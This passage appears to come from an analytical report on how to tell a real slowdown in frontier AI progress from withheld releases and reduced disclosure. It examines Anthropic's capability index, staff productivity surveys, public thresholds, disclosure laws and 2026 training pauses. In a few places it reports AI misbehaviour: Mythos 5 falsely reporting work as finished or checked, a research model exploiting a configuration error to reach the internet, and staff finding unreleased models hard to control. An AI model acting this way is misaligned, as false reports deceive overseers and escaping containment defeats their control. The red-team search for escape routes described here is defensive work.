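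The data support a slightly weaker conclusion. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their published intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 points for the gain. At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic would have gained 11.6 points in 63 days, so the observed gain of 2.4 is strong evidence against that rate. At 28.8 points a year, it would have gained 5.0, which is within one standard error of the observed gain. The June score is therefore consistent with both a return to the old pace and a near doubling of it.

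The intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculated them from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because the refits share so much data, their results vary too little. For a simple average, their spread is only half the true standard error. If the same holds for the AECI and Anthropic did not correct for it, even the faster rate of 67.4 is less than two standard errors away.

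In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a score of 162.1 points, the highest it had given any model but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. It saw no further change in slope but called the picture inconclusive because Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the trend. Despite the score, Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a model that didn't advance the frontier. Including it would have made the later slope look gentler, because the gain of 0.8 points was smaller than the old trend would have produced in the same period of about six weeks.

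Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace caused by AI. Its card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports none either.

### People or AI?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, and one way to cross it is for AI to compress two years of progress into one. The threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, so the cause of the Mythos jump matters as much as its size. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the models available at the time. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would reveal the research, though external reviewers received more detail.

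Anthropic also supported its conclusion by arguing that Mythos Preview couldn't have caused the jump that produced it, since earlier models would have done any automated work. In addition, when Anthropic followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had seemed to make a discovery independently but had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it mostly followed up claims of success, which could bias the comparison.

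The argument about earlier models is weak. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that if less capable models had already produced a large acceleration, a more capable one should produce a larger one.

The most disputed evidence is a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. It offered fixed options and included an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which may have influenced the answers. Despite the reported gain, Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold.

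Redwood Research objects that "productivity" could mean several things, such as how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or how many extra employees the AI is worth. Redwood prefers to ask how much faster everyone would have to work without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be equally well off. It guesses a factor of about 1.55, not 4.

Even a true fourfold gain in working speed wouldn't make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Redwood assumes that about two-thirds of progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs. With the compute for experiments unchanged, its estimate is

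speed of progress = ⅔ × (working speed)^a + ⅓

The exponent a measures how much research speeds up when work gets faster but compute limits experiments. Redwood's best guess is 0.55, and it finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the result depends on a, and its last row gives the value that Anthropic's 40-fold estimate would imply in the same formula.

| Exponent a | Progress if work is 4 times as fast | Working speed needed to double progress |
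|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 39 times |

A fourfold gain would already exceed Anthropic's threshold if the exponent were 0.7, but would fall far below it with the value implied by Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic says it used its best estimate of this relationship but doesn't give the number in the card. Redwood guesses that the gain is 1.55-fold, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, well short of a doubling. Its objection is therefore mainly that Anthropic's published reasoning is inadequate. It wants companies to publish the exact survey question, or third parties to interview staff.

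### Measures of research automation

Anthropic also tracks how much AI speeds up its own research and engineering, but for competitive reasons it publishes only some of these measures. In June it described the effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling, and in July as "short of" one. Anthropic didn't comment on dropping "well". The change may reflect faster progress or just an edit, and the public has no series of numbers to check it against.

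In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, while people still supervised that work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. It had reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May.

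These figures are shares of work, which are hard to convert into a speed. Suppose the 26% was measured in working hours, that this work no longer took people any time, and that the other 74% took as long as before. The same research would then finish 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Under these assumptions, the pace would double only when Claude led half the work. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time and staff may give Claude low-value tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. It could be larger if the extra work produces ideas that speed up everything else.

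The rise from 1% to 26% is therefore compatible with finding no doubling in September. The rise may also be too recent to affect the scores, because the work Claude led in August went into models that came out later. If the index measures acceleration, Anthropic's capability trend should steepen in later releases.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that completes well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A success rate that includes such tasks measures what people and AI achieve together. To show that the system was becoming more independent,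 OpenAI would have to report how much help each task needed and how that changed between models.

Ramez Naam, who had already argued that time horizons overstate real research ability, disputed both companies' evidence in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, and he converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive jump for Mythos Preview. The conversion may be unreliable, because at least one of his figures, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match Epoch's. His objection to OpenAI's results is more useful, since research tasks are closer to the work in question than a general index is. But flat scores on a few tasks wouldn't rule out gains on others.

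Anthropic's own examples also count against a strong interpretation of the 26%. The company reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case it described a software release as healthy after checking a single type of error, while tens of thousands of errors built up under other names. Anthropic used Claude to find these problems, so the counts may be too low.

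### What outside testers could check

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The results and a little extra information from Anthropic were consistent with an advance roughly on trend, but the tasks weren't hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment. This is independent but weak support for Anthropic's view, because METR relied partly on what Anthropic chose to share.

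Developers' own tests contain errors too. One Anthropic test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June the company discovered that earlier results had depended on which processor the test ran on. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, Mythos Preview's score rose to 60.8. The June card lists the previously published score as 42.4, but the April card listed it as 51.9.

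| Version of the results | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April card | 34.0 | 51.9 | 1.5 |
| June card, "published" values | 30.1 | 42.4 | 1.4 |
| June card, fixed hardware | 30.8 | 60.8 | 2.0 |

The apparent step between the same two models ranges from 1.4 to 2.0. Anthropic deserves credit for its correction, but readers could find the discrepancy only because the company had published the individual scores. Outsiders cannot check the unpublished benchmarks behind the AECI in the same way.

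### A threshold the public could check

Anterola and colleagues argue that companies' safety thresholds are hard to compare or audit because many rely on private tests. A company can then claim to meet the same standard as a rival while using a weaker one. For automated AI research, they propose measuring capability, establishing a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. Their threshold is progress at five times the trend for at least three months.

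By one calculation, Mythos Preview represented progress of 43.6 points a year against a baseline of 16.4, a ratio of 2.66. That ratio is within Anthropic's range of 1.86 to 4.3 and would not trigger the threshold.

The threshold of five times the baseline is 82 ECI points a year, so a developer would have to gain 20.5 points in three months to meet it. That gain would take 15 months at the baseline pace, and it is more than half of the 36.3 points by which the best public ECI score rose between GPT-4 and June 2026. At the rate calculated for Mythos Preview, a developer would gain 10.9 points in three months.

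Such a high threshold helps avoid false alarms. With the usual scatter of record ECI scores, a slope measured over three months has a standard error of nearly 7 points a year. A true doubling of the baseline pace would add 16.4 points a year, less than two and a half standard errors. A fivefold pace would add 65.6, which noise could hardly explain. But a developer could triple its pace and keep it there for years without reaching the threshold.

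Anterola and colleagues also differ from Anthropic in ignoring the cause of an acceleration. Anthropic objects to a threshold based on overall pace because more staff, better tools or more compute could trigger it. It uses overall pace only to rule out AI as a cause, reasoning that if progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it. This inference would fail if progress from human work fell from 14 points a year to 7 and AI contributed the other 7, because the total would be unchanged while AI did half the work. A threshold based on overall pace would miss that case too, but outsiders can at least check an overall rate, whereas Anthropic's evidence about the cause is confidential.

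The weakest part of a public threshold is that it depends on release dates. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company could avoid crossing it by delaying a release. Suppose a developer gains 22 points in three months. That is 88 points a year, or 5.4 times the baseline. If the company delays the release by a month, the same gain over four months is 66 points a year, or 4.0 times the baseline, which doesn't cross the threshold. Measuring from the first internal use of each model would prevent this, but an auditor would need the company's records to confirm the dates.

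### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

AI companies benefit from appearing to move fast. Investors pay for expected growth, customers prefer the company they think will lead, and researchers want to join it. Saying that AI now does a quarter of its research helps a company appear fast. A company that wants stricter regulation of its industry also has a reason to stress that dangerous capabilities are close.

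Anthropic also has reasons to report a slower pace. Crossing the automated-research threshold would commit it to stronger safeguards and could attract regulators, and explaining a jump in detail would help competitors. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity and argued in the same card that progress had not doubled. It has an interest in both findings, because the first makes the product look valuable and the second makes the risk look manageable.

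The figures may still be accurate. Anthropic published the upward bend before anyone outside could have measured it, and showed that its new public model was weaker than the one it withheld. Admissions like these are more credible than claims that serve only one purpose, though the second admission also advertised Mythos. The safest evidence is a figure the company must report on a fixed schedule, using a definition it chose before knowing the result. Anthropic's repeated use of the AECI comes fairly close, although the company keeps updating the benchmarks and refitting every score.

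### What regulators see and what the public sees

Several laws now require more information, but most of what would help to measure pace goes to officials.

| Rule or pledge | What officials or auditors can see | What the public gets | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | On request, a model's design, parameter count, training compute and test results | A summary of the training data | Documentation duty in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
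| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration and incident reports | A safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Access inside the company | Whatever the evaluators may publish | Voluntary pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI |

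The EU's AI Act comes closest to filling the gap in data on inputs. With documentation of each model's parameter count and training compute, officials could calculate the efficiency gains that outsiders can only estimate within wide ranges. But the Act treats this documentation as confidential, so public data would improve only if the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, published totals or ranges. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but did not make the documentation public.

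SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it doesn't require them to publish how much compute they used. Its provision on internal use is more relevant here, because it has large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models, including unreleased ones. Officials could learn from these summaries that a much stronger model exists months before its release. But the summaries don't have to include a comparable capability score, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

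WXXI News reports that developers must register under New York's RAISE Act from November 2026. Illinois has added an audit law. Audits could improve confidence in a company's figures, but an auditor who checks whether the company follows its safety policy won't necessarily check its rate of progress.

Embedded evaluators could do so more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor, but the accord is also voluntary and has no legal force.

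The value of such evaluators will depend on what they are allowed to examine and publish. They could run a preset list of benchmarks on every major internal model and record when each model was first used. They could then repeat Anthropic's slope calculation and publish the ratio, its uncertainty and the number of models behind it. The company would keep its test questions and research methods secret, and holding back a release would no longer change the result.

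## Telling a real slowdown from reduced disclosure

Distinguishing a real slowdown from the other explanations for rarer or smaller advances takes a combination of indicators, because each explanation affects them differently. The table shows the effects each explanation would have on its own.

| Indicator | Real slowdown | Reduced disclosure | Later or withheld releases | Failing benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
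| Slope of independently run tests | Falls | Unchanged | Falls while the lag grows | Falls near the ceiling |
| Results on fresh tests | Gains shrink | Unchanged | Gains shrink while the lag grows | Gains stay normal |
| Release lag | Unchanged | Unchanged, but harder to date | Grows | Unchanged |
| Paper counts | Fall or stay level | Fall | Little change | Unchanged |
| Open-weight lag | Shrinks, unless open developers slow down too | Grows if the hidden methods are hard to copy | Shrinks | Shrinks in points |
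| Price of a fixed capability | May keep falling | Keeps falling | Keeps falling, unless cheap models are late too | Seems to fall faster |
| Spending on chips and power | Falls first if money or power is the cause, otherwise keeps rising | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

### Which rows discriminate

A drop in published papers could result from either a slowdown or secrecy, and a shrinking lag between open-weight and closed models could result from either a slowdown or developers withholding models. Even slower improvement on independently run tests is consistent with three of the four columns.

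Slower score gains on new, independently run tests of promptly released models are much better evidence of a slowdown. Outsiders can run these tests however little the developer publishes, new questions leave room for higher scores, and a promptly released model is close to the best one the company has.

A new test has no past scores, so the tester has to run older models on it too. Suppose the tester uses older models of known ability to estimate that a 100-question test has a slope of 0.1 in the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and last year's best model scores 30%. If ability grows at the usual 14.2 ECI points a year, this year's best model should score about 64%. At half that pace, it should score about 47%. The 17-question gap is about two and a half times the chance error in the difference between two such scores, so one good test can provide fair evidence within a year.

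### Price and spending

The price of a fixed capability is the lowest price at which users can buy a given score. It can fall quickly, as when GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about a sixth of the cost per task. But a company whose best models have stopped improving can still make cheaper versions of them, and may assign more staff to that work. Falling prices are therefore weak evidence that the best models are still improving.

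Prices also depend on the market for chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If a developer halves the computing a task needs while chip time costs 30% more, its cost per task falls by only 35%. An analyst who sees only the price would underestimate the technical gain. A saturated test would lead the analyst to overestimate it, because cheap models also reach the test's ceiling and seem as good as expensive ones.

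Spending on chips and power measures what goes into AI development, so it can give early warning of a slowdown caused by a shortage of either. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power, allowing for better chips, grew about fourfold a year. The large cloud companies' capital spending grew by about 70% a year.

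But the industry total is a poor guide to the frontier. The five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. If total spending stalled, those two could keep increasing their computing power for a while by taking a larger share.

AI companies can increase their share of the world's computing power only so far. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, and within five years they use about 80% of it. Their growth would then have to fall towards the world's rate. Spending data would show this kind of real slowdown in advance, although Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because chips and methods would keep improving.

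Rising spending can't rule out a slowdown caused by something other than reduced spending. Much of the new computing capacity serves customers rather than research, and a company can double its chips while its researchers run short of ideas. A training pause of a few weeks also wouldn't show up in spending, because the company would keep its chips.

### Updating with likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule shows how far each observation should change an analyst's mind:

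odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if there has been a real slowdown, divided by its probability if there hasn't. The numbers in this example are invented.

An analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a real slowdown, or odds of 0.25. ECI growth then drops. The analyst thinks such a drop had a 60% chance of happening in a real slowdown and a 20% chance otherwise, mostly because companies might hold models back. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 0.75, or a probability of 43%.

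Growth in METR's time horizon and the Artificial Analysis index drops too. If the analyst treats each as another independent factor of 3, the odds become

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

and the probability rises to 87%. But the three measures cover many of the same models, so one withheld model can lower all of them. METR's drop is much less surprising once the ECI has dropped. Suppose it then has a 90% chance in a slowdown and 75% otherwise, a ratio of 1.2. With both down, the third drop has a 95% chance in a slowdown and 90% otherwise, a ratio of 1.06. The odds are now

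0.25 × 3 × 1.2 × 1.06 = 0.95

which is a probability of 49%. Counting related indicators as independent turned an even chance into near certainty. The mistake is easy to make with real data, since most of the results in Costa's audit came from METR.

If the analyst thinks a fall in paper counts is equally likely with and without a slowdown, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A test of a new model would be more useful, provided the developer can show that it released the model within two weeks of first using it. Suppose an outside laboratory tests such a model on fresh questions and finds half the expected gain. If that result has a 50% chance in a slowdown and a 10% chance otherwise, even given the earlier drops, the ratio is 5 and the probability of a slowdown rises to 83%. This result adds far more than the second and third indexes did together.

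### November 2024

In November 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) recounts that The Information and Bloomberg had just reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic. Many articles then declared that AI had hit a wall.

These were informed accounts of work inside the companies, but outsiders couldn't check them. They also concerned only one way of improving models, and since 12 September OpenAI had been selling access to two models that used another, o1-preview and o1-mini. According to Lovely, o1 became the first AI system to beat human experts on a set of hard science questions that month. In June 2023 the best model had barely beaten chance on them.

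The first row of the table would therefore have helped most. On today's ECI scale, o1-mini scored 7.4 points above the line through the earlier records. Nobody had calculated the ECI in November 2024, but an analyst could have run older models and o1-mini on the same tests. One model far above the old line would have been good evidence against a general stall, though not enough to establish a new trend.

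In November, METR published an independent test in which AI agents and human experts attempted new machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours. The median expert beat the agents when both had longer, but the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts at eight hours. The results showed how capable the agents were at the time, but without comparable results from earlier models, they couldn't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

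On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, claiming a large advance. Lovely reports that it solved about 72% of SWE-bench Verified, where the best score a year earlier was 4.4%, and improved on o1's science score by 10%. François Chollet, a sceptical expert who co-created the ARC-AGI tests, called it a genuine breakthrough. Most outsiders couldn't test o3 until April 2025, when the released version scored 147.0 on the ECI, 4.3 points more than o1.

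News coverage was a bad indicator of progress throughout. Many mainstream outlets did not mention o3 in the weeks after its announcement, while headlines in the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times suggested that AI was slowing down. Lovely's explanation is that most people don't do graduate-level science and so can't see models improving at it. Models already handled everyday conversation so well that it could show little further improvement.

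The sceptics were largely right that scaling up pre-training alone was no longer enough to lead the field. GPT-4.5 never set an ECI record despite its larger training run, and reasoning models have set every record since September 2024. But they were wrong to infer that progress as a whole had stalled, because developers had already found another source of gains.

### Paused training in 2026

In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused". This fitted the public evidence, since no model had set an ECI record since 9 June and OpenAI had just announced a pause in training. But companies were doing three different things around this time: pausing training, withholding finished models and saying little about either. Only pausing training can directly slow the internal frontier.

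After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code. It then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Some smaller training runs had resumed by 18 August, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that run restarted on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other workloads had to wait for more secure environments. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had delayed frontier research, so this was a real slowdown in its work.

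OpenAI began a second pause in training on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

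Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its latest delay, which Dario Amodei announced on 30 November, moves the start of pre-training for its next model to January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He called this a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, reports a delay of at least six weeks from the original November start.

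These pauses are short compared with the errors in any capability series. The table shows how far each company would have fallen behind the usual 14.2 ECI points a year if it had made no progress during the period.

| Company and work affected | Length | Most it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, summer | Two weeks | 0.5 points |
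| OpenAI, training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic, start of the next pre-training run | Six weeks | 1.6 points |

The real effect is probably smaller, since other research continued. Record scores typically scatter by about 1.2 points around the trend line, so even the combined effect of OpenAI's two pauses couldn't be seen on a chart of the public frontier. Anthropic's delay would also be hard to see. It is unlikely to affect public scores before mid-2027, because pre-training, post-training and the release lag all come first.

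After a single pause of a few weeks, the frontier rises at its old rate, a little below where it would have been. A rule that applies to every new model can change that long-run rate. Amodei announced such a rule as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

The size of the effect depends on how much capability research relies on the newest model. Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came out 63 days apart. If all capability research had to wait 14 days, a 63-day cycle would become 77 days and the pace would fall by 18%. The real effect should be much smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model and people still lead most of the work. Techtrenches.dev reports that Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading developer. On the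 same extreme assumption, that would cut the pace by about half or more.

Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic has delayed anything because, as Techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be able to confirm the dates.

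### Withheld models and silence in 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in late November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described difficulties controlling the unreleased models. The companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some staff wanted to stop training new ones. If the sources are right, the companies' internal models had moved well ahead of their public ones, the opposite of what a real slowdown would produce.

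Anonymous sources can exaggerate, and employees who want stricter safety rules have a reason to stress how strong the models are. But outsiders can check some of the evidence. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. According to the article, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, said they had formally verified the proof. One success in mathematics doesn't show how far ahead the model is in other fields.

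Both companies are still releasing models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. These releases don't show that research continued at full speed, because most of the models' ability may come from work done before the pauses.

OpenAI reported an 11-day pause in training, which puts the start on 20 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so someone relying on announcements would have recorded a pause of 33 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September incident to the 2nd, which would make the pause 29 days if it began then.

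Public statements about pace are also easy to confuse with measurements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span on 12 September. They were partly responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. An executive's call for a slowdown usually implies that one hasn't happened yet.

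### OpenAI's training loss

On 22 November OpenAI disclosed its pre-training loss, an internal measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. He wants developers to use the measure to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

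The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, so lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and the recent model 47%.

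OpenAI says its models' loss began to fall much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and compute and only partly because of automation. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also describes a remarkable acceleration in the published curve. The curve is direct evidence against a real slowdown at OpenAI, because the company can measure the loss of models it never releases. Sceptics were right in 2024 that gains from pre-training had become hard to get, but those gains later sped up again.

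The measure has serious gaps, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several that Pachocki acknowledges. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable but doesn't lower its loss, so this series would not have shown the advance that o1 brought. It also can't show how much the pauses in reinforcement learning slowed progress. Developers use different test texts, so their figures are hard to compare.

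The loss can't reach zero either, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the lowest possible value is unknown. If it were 0.5 (an invented figure), the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the avoidable error, although the loss fell by only 16%. As models approach the minimum, smaller drops in loss could therefore look like a slowdown even when the models are improving as fast as before.

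The evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that developers withheld releases and took short, partial pauses, but it doesn't support a lasting slowdown in frontier progress inside the companies. The case is stronger for OpenAI, which has published its loss, than for Anthropic, whose next pre-training run had not yet begun.

### Common wrong inferences

A gap between records doesn't prove that progress has stopped, though people often read it that way. If progress has continued at the same pace, the next record lands close to the old trend line, as GPT-6 Astra did in September. In a real slowdown, the next record falls below the line and later ones fall further behind it.

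A flat score on a well-known test can also be mistaken for a slowdown when the test is saturated. In that case, scores on harder tests keep rising, whereas they would flatten too if research had stalled.

With a release lag of three and a half months, a pause that began on 20 September would start to affect public scores only in early January. Some analysts date a slowdown from the day a company announces a pause, but if a curve bends on that day, the likely cause is a change in releases or in the test.

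A steady flow of releases can be just as misleading if research has slowed and the developer is releasing models it had held in reserve. The gap between staff first using a model and its public release then shrinks with each new model, until the reserve runs out and the gains in public models shrink abruptly. Analysts can't foresee this drop without knowing when staff first used each model.

Adding an unreleased model's results to a chart of public models can also create a false slowdown. The chart jumps when the developer announces the results, then looks flat until a public model catches up. This happened after OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024. If the flat stretch disappears when the analyst plots public and unreleased models separately, mixing them caused it.
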